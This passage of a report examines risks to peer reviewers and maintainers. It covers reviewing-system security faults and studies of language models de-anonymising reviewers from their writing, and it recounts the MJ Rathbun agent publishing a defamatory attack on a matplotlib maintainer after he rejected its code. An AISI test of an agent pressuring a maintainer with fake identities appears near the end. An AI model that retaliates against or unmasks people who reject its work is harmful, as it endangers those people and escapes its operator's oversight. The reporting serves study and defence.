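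They also promised that papers whose reviewers had been exposed would get different reviewers when resubmitted during the next few cycles. Reviewers who had criticised a paper would therefore not have to judge its next version when the authors might know their names. ICLR could not offer this, since it reviews each paper once and rejected authors usually submit to another conference.

The same fault had very different effects at the two venues. ICLR reviewers could still change their scores, and a large dataset of names from ICLR was circulating. ACL Rolling Review had mostly finished reviewing and could solve its problem by replacing the chairs of nine papers, which the organisers identified from the logs.

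### The HotCRP breach of January 2026

On 16 January 2026, seven weeks after the leak, an attacker broke into HotCRP, another peer review system, which many computer security conferences use. The attacker used a fault to download about 500 papers submitted to CCS 2026, a leading security conference, before being stopped (Kohler, 2026, *Security notice 202601*). The attacker could not choose which papers to download and could not see authors' names, reviewers' names or reviews. Kohler, who runs HotCRP, found no sign of bulk downloads from other conferences.

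This breach harmed authors by letting somebody read or copy their unpublished work, but it did not expose reviewers. A break-in at a reviewing system therefore endangers gatekeepers only if it reaches the records that connect people to papers, which HotCRP protected in this case.

*PT-2026-54851* (2026), a listing Positive Technologies published in July 2026, reproduces the announcement of a separate HotCRP fault that had existed since 2017. The fault's discoverers said HotCRP had already fixed it. According to vuln.today, which catalogues security faults, a logged-in user could test whether a particular person had written an anonymous review or comment. The user had to guess the name first, so this was slower than the OpenReview fault, which returned the name directly, but guessing would not have taken long in a small field with a dozen plausible reviewers.

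There is no public evidence that anyone used this fault against a reviewer, and vuln.today found no published code for exploiting it. But the fault went unnoticed or unreported for about nine years. During that time, reviewers at the affected conferences had less protection than they thought, and nobody can be sure that all of them stayed anonymous.

According to vuln.today, another HotCRP fault between October 2025 and January 2026 let authors submit a malicious document that could take over the HotCRP access of a person who opened it. Reviewers have to open the documents that authors send them, so they cannot easily avoid this kind of attack by being careful. HotCRP has fixed the fault, and vuln.today does not report any victims.

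### Money for security since the leak

Pineau and colleagues describe OpenReview as "chronically underfunded", with a staff less than a third the size of that of arXiv, the field's main preprint server. The small staff may help explain why a basic permission check was missing and, if root is right about the email, why a warning went unanswered.

Three groups of donors came forward within a month:

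| Donor | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Foundation, 15 December 2025 | $500,000 | More staff, stronger security and better protection against manipulation of reviews |
| ICML, 15 December 2025 | Double its previous donation (amount not stated) | More staff, more thorough security audits and a bug bounty |
| Pineau and colleagues, 18 December 2025 | $1,000,000 between them | General support, including security |

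The first two donors, NeurIPS and ICML, linked their gifts to the leak. NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community’s Infrastructure* (2025) describes a need to protect peer review from growing security threats, and ICML's *To Our Reviewers* (2025) opens with the attack on OpenReview. ICML published its statement as it began to recruit reviewers for 2026, and promised free registration to more of those who write excellent reviews. Pineau and colleagues ask for help keeping the platform secure but do not mention the leak.

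The two stated amounts total $1.5 million, or a little over $5 for each paper OpenReview handled in 2025. That is a lot for an organisation with few staff, but a single round of donations cannot pay permanent salaries. ICML's plan is the most specific to the leak, because an outside audit might have found the missing check before an attacker did.

A bug bounty pays people who report faults privately. One could have helped in November 2025, when those who discovered the fault could either warn OpenReview or pass the trick on to friends. OpenReview asks anyone who finds a vulnerability to report it through a contact form as soon as possible and not to post about it elsewhere, but its help page, *What should I do if I find a vulnerability in OpenReview?*, does not mention a reward.

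## Identifying reviewers from their writing without a leak

The text of a review can still give clues to who wrote it, even though the fault in OpenReview has been closed. In 2026 several research groups tested whether software can work out who wrote an anonymous text. The strongest methods pick out the right paper or person for about half of the reviews they were tested on, without access to private records. They also make many mistakes, so an author whose paper was rejected could retaliate against someone who never reviewed it. None of these studies reports an author using such a method against a reviewer.

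### Matching a review to the reviewer's own paper

Many reviewers also submit a paper in the same round, and *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) exploits this overlap. Its method, also called ECHO, takes an anonymous review and searches for the paper its writer submitted. It does not need a list of reviewers or earlier reviews by the same person.

ECHO uses two kinds of evidence. The first is subject knowledge, which shows in the methods a reviewer brings up, the terms they prefer and the assumptions they question. Most of a review's content comes from the paper under review, so ECHO looks for a candidate who fits unusually well compared with others in the same field.

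The second is writing style, including sentence length, punctuation, hedging and the use of common words. ECHO compares the review's style with the candidates' published replies to their own reviewers. For part of this comparison, it blanks out technical terms so that two texts don't look alike just because they share a topic. After ranking the candidates on both kinds of evidence, it uses a language model to compare the review with each of the top 20 and adjust their order.

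Wang and Luo tested ECHO on F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their reports, so that they could check its answers. They removed names, affiliations and other direct clues, and checked 500 of the cleaned reviews by hand. The final test used 298 reviews by 256 people who had also published on the platform. For each review, ECHO had to find the writer's paper among a median of 414 candidates from the same research area.

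| Method | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model | 34.6% | 63.4% |
| ECHO with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.3% | 64.8% |
| ECHO with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 56.4% | 66.4% |

The top-ten figures barely differ because the language model reorders only the first 20 candidates, which included the right paper for 67.4% of reviews. When Wang and Luo had Astra read every candidate for 20 of the reviews, it put the right paper in the top ten for 19.

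Style and subject knowledge both helped. The cheaper version put the right paper first for 28.9% of reviews when the initial ranking left out style, and for 24.8% when it left out subject knowledge. Some of ECHO's success may come from reviewers' references to their own work, which could remain in the cleaned reviews but are removed in a stricter version of the dataset. Real reviews contain such references too.

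ECHO is also cheap. Running it with Luna cost $2.74 for all 298 reviews, or about a cent each, and running it with Astra cost about 48 cents each. Cost would not stop an operator who already pays for a system that writes papers.

### What four guesses would tell a rejected author

Suppose a rejected paper had four reviewers, who all submitted papers of their own, and ECHO's first guess for each reviewer has a 34.6% chance of being right. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the four guesses is right is 1 − 0.654⁴, or about 82%.

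On average, 2.6 of the four guesses are wrong (4 × 0.654), and all four are right only 1.4% of the time. With Astra's 56.4% accuracy, the chance of at least one correct guess rises to 96%, but an average of 1.7 guesses are still wrong.

The errors may not be independent. If all four reviewers work in a subfield full of similar papers, ECHO may fail on all of them. That would lower the 82% but not change the average number of wrong guesses.

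Even a correct match identifies only a paper, and any of its authors could have written the review. If each of the four top-ranked papers has five different authors, a rejected author who complained about all 20 people would on average name only 1.4 actual reviewers. If the rejected author instead took the top-ranked paper for a single review and picked one of its five authors at random, the guess would be right about 7% of the time.

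A wrongly accused researcher would find it hard to clear their name. The program chairs could confirm that the person had not reviewed the paper, but each denial would help the accuser identify the real reviewer by elimination. If the chairs refused to comment, as they probably should, the accusation would stand. A careless attacker could therefore do more harm to the people they wrongly accuse than to the reviewer.

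While ICLR is still reviewing, an ECHO match leads to another anonymous paper, unless its authors have posted a preprint. ECHO would therefore be more useful for revenge after the decisions, when the authors' names are public, than for pressuring a reviewer to raise a score.

### Would it work at a machine-learning conference?

Wang and Luo warn that their success rates may not carry over to conferences. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions, many times the number of candidates in their test. F1000 also covers many disciplines, so its papers within one broad area may differ more than papers within one part of machine learning. If so, it would be harder to tell machine learning researchers apart by subject using ECHO.

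The style evidence would probably be weaker too. Individual authors sign their replies on F1000, and Wang and Luo used only replies written by the reviewer in question. A conference rebuttal usually comes from the whole team, and a co-author may have written most of it. In the test, the reviewer's own paper was also always among the candidates, but a real attacker could not be sure that a reviewer had submitted anything.

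In one respect, a real attacker would have an easier task than Wang and Luo, who kept only one paper by each reviewer among the candidates to avoid having several right answers. Many ICLR authors submit more than one paper, and a match to any of them would help to identify the reviewer.

A larger pool costs more to search, but not prohibitively. In the 20-review test, Astra read 9,604 candidates for $228, or about 2.4 cents each. At that price, comparing one review with every ICLR 2026 submission would cost about $460, which is a lot for a student but little for a company.

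Reviewers are harder to identify at conferences that keep reviews or submissions private during reviewing, and Wang and Luo exclude these conferences. A rejected NeurIPS author could still compare their reviews with the accepted papers once those appear, but would miss any reviewer whose own paper was rejected and never made public.

The closest test on real ICLR reviews addresses the slightly different problem of finding other reviews by the same person. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, collected 147,367 anonymous reviews from ICLR 2023 to 2025. Given one review, their method narrows the collection to 2,000 similar reviews, then has a language model compare them in small groups and keep the most likely matches, as in a knockout tournament.

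Nine volunteers tried it on 25 of their own reviews and reported which results they had written. The top five results included another of the volunteer's reviews in 28% of cases, and the top 20 did in 44%. Random results would have done so in 0.03% and 0.13% of cases. With only 25 cases, the true rate for the top five could plausibly be from about 12% to 49%. The researchers also had to trust the volunteers' answers.

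The method links one anonymous review to another without naming the reviewer, but it gives some support to the worry that ICLR's public archive makes its reviewers easier to trace.

### Asking a language model for the reviewer's name

A more direct attack doesn't require a list of candidates. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper describes giving 125 words of her own writing to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini named two other well-known writers. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that one of its journalists got a similar result with a passage from his book, but that Claude could not identify people who had not published anything under their real names.

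*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) tested the idea on real conference reviews. Co-author Hal Daumé III had been a program chair of ICML 2020 and still had access to its reviews, which the conference never published. With approval from a university ethics board, he gave language models the text of 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people, one review at a time. The models had no web access, list of reviewers or other writing samples.

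Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had been public, so the models cannot have memorised the answers and must have identified the reviewers from their published work.

This is a more serious threat than ECHO. It produces a person's name instead of a list of co-authors, and it works even at conferences that publish nothing about rejected papers, since rejected authors still have the reviews they received. The closed model ICML used in 2020 would not have protected reviewers against it.

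The 55.4% may overstate the risk to people reviewing today. Researchers who reviewed for ICML in 2020 have had six years to publish more, and some who were unknown students then are now well known. Their reviews also predate ChatGPT. When Desai and colleagues tested more recent public reviews from journals, the models identified the writers of only 1% to 4% of the reviews that Pangram's detector labelled AI-generated. Pangram estimates that AI wrote 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews, which suggests that many current reviewers have hidden their style, perhaps unintentionally.

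The models also gave a confidence level with each answer, which could help an attacker avoid mistakes. On the study's public texts, which included journal reviews, stories and online comments, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its confidence was 25% or more. It reached that level on a quarter of the texts. An attacker who used only those answers would make far fewer false accusations than one who trusted every ECHO match, but about one accusation in eight would still be wrong.

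### Well-known reviewers are easier to name

Desai and colleagues found that a model is much better at identifying reviewers whose names it rates as familiar. They asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It correctly named the reviewer for none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3.

For a smaller test, six researchers contributed 398 of their own reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior researchers from 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four from 23% of theirs. PhD students therefore have some protection from this method, but they have less from ECHO because a single submitted paper may be enough for a match.

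Area chairs may be harder to identify from their writing than reviewers. In the same test, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which were much shorter. All 132 meta-reviews came from two people, so the 31% figure is weak evidence about area chairs in general. Still, a text that mostly summarises other people's opinions probably reveals less about its writer.

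Reviewers also reveal their identity by citing their own papers. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the journal reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of those who did not. Leaving out self-citations is an easy precaution, but sometimes the reviewer's own paper is one the authors should have cited.

### Agents that search the web

An AI agent can search the web instead of relying on what the model remembers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, named the wrong person for 7%, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

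These users had not tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. A second test is closer to peer review. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the team judged nine of the answers correct. A reviewer who describes their own experience with a method reveals similar information.

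Older systems did much worse without a prepared list of suspects. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent on GPT-4.1 and had it try to identify who wrote each of 1,000 news articles. Its list of 20 suspects included the right journalist in 1.2% of cases, and in 78.1% when it had a database of journalists and their articles. A conference that publishes its authors' names and papers supplies much of such a database.

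### Comparing models with people

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, August 2026) compared a language model with human researchers at identifying who wrote a paper. Both had only a title, an abstract and five possible authors, four of whom worked on similar topics. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model trained before the papers appeared, chose correctly in 42% of cases. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, were right in 11%.

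The comparison with human researchers makes the model look better than it was. With five candidates, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the model was right twice as often as chance, while the researchers did worse than chance. They may have been drawn to better-known names on the list, or the small sample may have been unrepresentative. Specialists in the subfield would probably do better.

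The study also concerns authors, not reviewers. It suggests that a paper's choice of problem can help identify its author even without distinctive prose or citations. This helps explain why subject knowledge helps ECHO so much, and why changing a review's wording removes only part of the evidence of who wrote it.

### Rewriting a review to hide its author

To avoid being identified, a reviewer could ask a language model to rewrite a review before submitting it. Wang and Luo tested a light rewrite, which corrected the grammar and improved clarity, and a heavy one, which put every point into neutral academic English. They then ran ECHO with Luna on the rewritten reviews.

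| Version of the review | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6% | 63.4% |
| Light rewrite | 22.1% | 56.7% |
| Heavy rewrite | 20.5% | 49.7% |

By Wang and Luo's measure, heavy rewriting removed about 60% of the identifying information in a review's style but less than 3% of that in its subject matter. In the example with four reviewers, it would cut the chance that at least one first guess is correct from 82% to 60%. The average number of wrong guesses would rise from 2.6 to 3.2, so rewriting protects reviewers partly by making an attacker more likely to blame someone else. An attacker who adjusted ECHO to rewritten text might recover some of the lost accuracy.

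Rewriting worked better against models that had to name the reviewer unaided. Desai and colleagues had Argon disguise the style of the reviews contributed by the six researchers. The share for which Argon and Opus 5.5 named the right person fell from 41% to about 15%. Desai's team did not test the rewritten reviews on Fable 5.2, which would probably have named the right person more often.

The second Zhang and Zhang paper proposes a more targeted version. The agent explains which features point to a writer, such as a favourite technical term or an unusual sentence structure, then turns the explanation into rewriting instructions that a reviewer could also follow by hand. But the most revealing part of a review may be a specialist objection that only a few people would think of, and removing it would make the review less useful.

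ICML 2026's Policy A would have ruled out this defence. At ICLR 2027, a reviewer can disguise their style while the organisers keep the original assessment, but the published version may still look AI-generated. A rejected author who cannot identify the reviewer could instead accuse them of having a chatbot do the review.

AI companies could also make their models refuse to identify people. In ECHO, Opus 5.5 declined 9.2% of the comparisons and OpenAI's models declined none. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 online comments when run through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when run through the API. An operator running its own agent would normally use the API, where refusals offered almost no protection.

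## The AI agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the best-known case of an AI agent attacking a gatekeeper, the target was easy to identify because he had made his decision under his own name. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

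Maintainers do for software roughly what reviewers and area chairs do for papers. Programmers propose changes to matplotlib by opening pull requests on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code, and a maintainer accepts or closes each one. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, so a bad change could affect many users.

### From the code change to the apology

Shambaugh describes the case in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, which share the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. OpenClaw had come out about two weeks earlier, around the same time as moltbook, a social network for such agents. Before then, Shambaugh writes, the problem had been people pasting in code from chatbots.

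Matplotlib requires a person to take part in every code contribution and to show that they understand it. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares open-source projects' rules on AI, quotes a stricter line from matplotlib's contributing guide that bars bots and agents from "directly interacting with the project". Maintainers may ban users who break the rules or report them to GitHub. None of the other policies in the comparison explicitly banned agents and set out consequences. MJ Rathbun was also sending code to other projects, but only matplotlib enforced its policy against the agent.

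The agent picked a task that Shambaugh had written up himself. He had noticed that replacing one common function with another could make matplotlib slightly faster. He spent longer describing the problem and measuring the gain than he would have spent making the change, because he wanted to leave an easy first task for someone new to the project.

Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's own website, describes how the agent first wrote a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated checks failed because the replacement doesn't work for every shape of array. The agent then limited the change to three places where it was safe and measured a 36% reduction in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. On 11 February Shambaugh closed the pull request without commenting on the code, explaining that the task was for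 human contributors.

Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026) lists what the agent did next. It retrieved Shambaugh's GitHub profile and his past submissions to matplotlib, and found at least seven accepted changes that improved speed. One had achieved a gain of 25%, so the agent accused him of hypocrisy for closing a request that offered 36%. It published the attack on its website and linked to it under the closed request. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the comment, which ended "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." According to the agent, only two hours passed between submitting the code and this public dispute. (Its post about the failed first attempt has the previous day's date, so the two hours may not include that.)

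The agent presented guesses about Shambaugh's motives as fact, writing that its work had made him doubt his own value and that he was protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post also contained invented details, ignored the context, and used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this".

In *Two Hours of War* the agent also drew lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". It planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. By 12 February it had instead apologised on GitHub and in another post, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

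The agent was right that Shambaugh had closed the request without judging the code. The maintainers discussed the code afterwards and decided the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth the effort. Shambaugh writes in *More Things Have Happened* that they would not have accepted it anyway. One of his readers objected that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for that reason. But maintainers would then have to assess every agent's code on its merits, and the rule exists to spare volunteers that work.

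### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. In *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement, which describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

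The operator had told the agent to set itself reminders to check GitHub for mentions of its name, find projects, submit code and answer comments. The operator had also told it to blog frequently, so they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. The agent therefore already had somewhere to publish and did not need approval for each post.

Most of the operator's own messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, they told the agent to act more professionally. They deny ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but it stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".)

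OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and can edit. The operator shared MJ Rathbun's file. Its first lines describe the agent as a "scientific programming God". Later lines contain instructions to have strong opinions, resist bullying by humans or AI, and support free speech. The file also has rules against being "an asshole" and leaking private information. It contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

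Shambaugh is unsure who wrote which lines. A person probably wrote "Your a scientific programming God!", with its spelling mistake, but other lines read like AI text. The operator did not know when the instructions about free speech and not standing down had appeared or changed. If the agent added them itself, it became more combative without anyone deciding it should.

The agent posted its own copy of the file, which matches the operator's except that the last few lines are missing. This is weak confirmation, since the operator could also publish on the agent's website.

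### Did the agent decide to attack?

After reading the operator's statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an AI wrote the post or produced it with a chatbot.

The GitHub records are strong evidence against a human impostor. For *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh collected the account's public activity using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. Shambaugh also thinks the research and two posts of around 1,000 words each came too quickly for a person to have produced by hand.

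The same records are much weaker evidence against the operator having ordered the post. An agent can run for 59 hours and receive a one-line instruction in the eighth hour, and its public activity would look the same either way. The case against a direct order therefore depends mostly on the operator's own account and on motive. There was little reason to expect the post to attract attention, and the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to stir up trouble.

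Shambaugh also sees the attack staying online after the apology as a sign that nobody was supervising the agent. That is less convincing, because the operator admits to reading and replying to the agent's reports of criticism. The operator has never explained why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to stop it.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that nobody could tell from public information whether the agent was autonomous or a person pretending to be one. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's (2026) blog post *Malicious AI*, wrote that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this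 on its own, but its owner could just as easily have told it to.

The sceptics' objection still stands after the operator's statement. Shambaugh has no logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub, and he accepts that the statement and the personality file could be made up. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that none could see everything the agent was doing, which means no single company's records could settle the question. Shambaugh also cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on moltbook.

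The operator's usual routine also makes the three explanations harder to tell apart. If the agent reported that Shambaugh had closed its request and the operator typed "you respond", a person knew about the rejection and left the response to the software. Shambaugh would probably count this as autonomous, but it differs from a case in which nobody was watching the agent.

Shambaugh argues that it matters little to the rest of the world whether somebody used a cheap, untraceable tool for harassment or an agent acted alone in attacking a person who stood in its way. But the difference does affect how many people could set off such an attack, because an operator whose agent acts alone only needs to be careless, not to hold a grudge. If MJ Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, they had no quarrel with Shambaugh.

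A company's wish to stay on good terms with conferences protects reviewers only if the company controls what its agent publishes.

### The effect on Shambaugh

Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post and found the agent's outburst almost endearing, but that the appropriate response was "terror". He worried more about the post's future readers. If an employer asked a chatbot to assess his job application, for instance, the chatbot might find the post and repeat its accusations.

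He does not report that this has happened. When he asked several chatbots to research the case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two of his readers suggested that Anthropic's Claude refused for a different reason: all over the agent's GitHub pages, people had posted a piece of text that makes the model stop responding.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he happened to see online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. His impression was that people who had read his account or the full GitHub discussion were less likely to agree with the agent. He mentions no damage to his career or his position at matplotlib. His assessment of the attack changed within days, from "ineffectual" in his first post to "effective" in his second.

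He also considers himself unusually well prepared. He knew that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger coming after him in person. He had tried similar tools and understood how they worked. Before the attack he had removed his details from companies that sell personal data, frozen his credit reports and been careful about what he posted under his real name. He had several free hours that day to start writing a reply, which he published on 12 February.

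A PhD student named in such a post might have none of these advantages. Most could find a colleague who understood AI agents, but they might not know at first that an agent had written the post. An angry 1,100-word attack from a stranger is more frightening to students if it might have been written by a person who knows where they work.

### Invented quotations in the news

On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. It attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written, and the site had not contacted him. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations.

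One of the article's two authors later took responsibility. He said he had been ill and rushing to finish, and had accidentally used a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog post instead of Shambaugh's own words, according to 404 Media. Ars Technica withdrew the article that Friday, and its editor-in-chief later apologised.

The quotations that Shambaugh and 404 Media reproduce are bland and fairly close to his real opinions. They did not add to the agent's accusations, but they made the public record less reliable while people were trying to find out what had happened. When the site withdrew the article, some readers took its notice that the article "did not meet our standards" to mean that the story of the attack was wrong. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why it had retracted it, so he had to correct a sympathetic news report as well as answer the attack.

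### Why a bad reputation does not stop an agent

Shambaugh argues that Ars Technica and its reporter had reasons to admit their mistake that an agent lacks. The site depends on its readers' trust. They knew whom to blame for the false quotations, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under the site's statement about the mistake. An agent is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated", so its operator can delete it, change its personality or start another under a new name, and lose almost nothing.

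MJ Rathbun's account, blog and visible history gave it something like a reputation, which other projects could check before accepting its code. But a bad history only helps people who recognise the account, and the operator kept their own reputation intact by coming forward anonymously.

The agent made a related argument on GitHub, writing that a boss can dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. This is wrong, since the operator can switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked the operator to do so, and the account has since gone inactive. He also asked GitHub to leave the account online as evidence. Switching off an agent prevents further attacks by that copy, but it does not discourage anyone from starting another.

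A cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, gives some support to the worry about disposable identities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in July, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it does not know how likely such behaviour would be under other conditions.

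### Maintainers and reviewers compared

Maintainers like Shambaugh and conference reviewers are often unpaid, and both turn down other people's work. They differ in how easily an attacker could find them and in what an attack could achieve.

| | Matplotlib maintainer | Conference reviewer or area chair |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Public on each decision | Hidden unless something reveals it |
| Record of the decision | Public, including the discussion | Public at ICLR; at NeurIPS, public for rejected papers only if the authors choose |
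| Speed of refusal | Hours or days | Reviews after about seven weeks and a decision after four months in ICLR 2026's timetable |
| What pressure could gain | Acceptance of the code, even after a first refusal | A higher score before the decision, and mainly revenge afterwards |

The most important difference is that ICLR reviewers are anonymous. MJ Rathbun could look up Shambaugh's profile with a single command, but an agent with a rejected ICLR paper would first have to identify the reviewer from the text of a review, and might well attack the wrong person.

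Shambaugh's past work also appeared under the same name as his decision, and the agent used that work to accuse him of hypocrisy. An agent that knew a reviewer's name could find similar material. If the reviewer had criticised a paper for testing its method on only two datasets, for example, the agent could search the reviewer's own papers for one that did the same.

Shambaugh applied a rule about who may contribute and did not assess the code. The closest equivalent at a conference is a desk rejection, such as those of AI-written position papers at NeurIPS, which an automated author could blame on a named organiser. The matplotlib case is therefore more of a warning to organisers than to ordinary reviewers.

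A public record helps both the accuser and the accused. The agent could post its accusation directly under the decision, where other contributors would see it, but readers could check on the same page what Shambaugh had written. ICLR's public reviews would give a named reviewer some of the same protection. If a NeurIPS review was unpublished, a rejected author could quote its harshest sentence on a blog, and readers couldn't see the rest.

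A reviewer would also find it harder to answer such an attack. Shambaugh replied in public under his own name, and his account became the main source for the story. Reviewers who publicly defended their review would confirm that they wrote it, even if the attacker had only been guessing. They might have to leave the accusation unanswered or ask the conference to respond.

The slower pace of conferences gives reviewers only limited protection. Four months may be long enough for a disappointed person to calm down, but an agent can keep the paper, the reviews and a reminder in its files and return to them when the decision arrives. The delay does give an operator more time to notice a problem. More importantly, a major conference takes submissions once a year, while an agent can send code to many projects in one day, so each agent would receive far fewer refusals from conferences than from software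 projects.

Pressure is also more likely to work on a maintainer than on a reviewer or area chair. Maintainers can reopen a closed pull request, and the agent had considered appealing to Shambaugh's colleagues. At a conference, changing one person's mind may not be enough, and the programme is hard to change after the decisions are out.

An attacker can also benefit much more from software than from a paper. Anyone who gets malicious code into a popular library may gain access to its users' computers, which would interest criminals and foreign governments. An accepted paper brings publicity and prestige, mainly to its authors and their employer. Reviewers therefore probably have fewer potential attackers than maintainers.

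But reviewers cannot assume that an agent will leave them alone because it has nothing to gain. MJ Rathbun's change would have saved about seven microseconds in the agent's own test, and the attack had no realistic chance of getting it accepted.

### No known case at a conference

No automated author or its operator is publicly known to have attacked a conference reviewer over a rejected paper. The closest case followed the OpenReview leak, when outsiders threatened reviewers and tried to bribe them, but ICLR did not connect these outsiders to AI-written papers.

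AI systems have also had few opportunities to retaliate against reviewers. None of the companies behind the AI-written papers of 2025 describes giving its system a way to contact reviewers, and agents like MJ Rathbun, which can publish what they like, have become common only since early 2026. The absence of attacks so far is weak evidence of what would happen if many such agents began submitting papers.

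Some cases may also have gone unnoticed. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the attack on Shambaugh, but it relies on people to send in reports. On 14 November 2026, Matias (2026), who researches online communities, shared Shambaugh's story on Mastodon and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. He expects both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

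Reviewers have less reason than maintainers to report an attack publicly. Shambaugh lost no privacy by describing the attack on him, because the agent had already named him and his decision was public. To explain a threatening email, a reviewer would have to reveal which paper they had reviewed. They might prefer to tell only the program chairs, and they might never learn whether a person or an agent sent the email.

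## Protections for reviewers: penalties, identity checks and automated review

Conferences can protect reviewers by punishing attackers, checking identities before giving people accounts, or having software do some of the reviewing. Punishments and identity checks work much better against researchers than against strangers. Automated review leaves fewer people to attack, but someone still has to decide which papers to accept.

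### Whom conference penalties can reach

The penalties that ACL and NeurIPS threatened after the OpenReview leak only take away things that a conference controls.

| Attacker | What the conference can take away | Why the penalty may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher or company that publishes under its own name | Current papers, future submissions and a place at the meeting | The conference first has to trace the attack to them |
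| A friend or employee of the author, with no paper of their own | Nothing from the attacker directly | Punishing the author is unfair without proof that they were involved |
| An anonymous operator who submits through somebody else | The paper and the other person's account | The operator can find another person to submit |
| A stranger | An OpenReview account, if they have one | They can open another or attack from elsewhere |

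A ban would therefore worry a company like Sakana AI or Intology, which wants to keep publishing, but not the outsiders who threatened ICLR's reviewers. It would also have had little effect on MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator. The Decoder reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so losing an account would not have affected anything the operator did under their real name.

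When an agent attacks a reviewer without instructions, penalties can prevent the attack only if they make the agent's operator more careful beforehand. Neither ACL nor NeurIPS said whether authors are responsible for what their agents do to reviewers. A conference could make them responsible, as ICLR makes authors responsible for everything in a paper. A company might then stop its agent from publishing without approval.

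That rule would need a high standard of proof. Otherwise someone could publish an attack in the name of a rival's agent and get the rival's papers rejected.

### Defamation law in the United States

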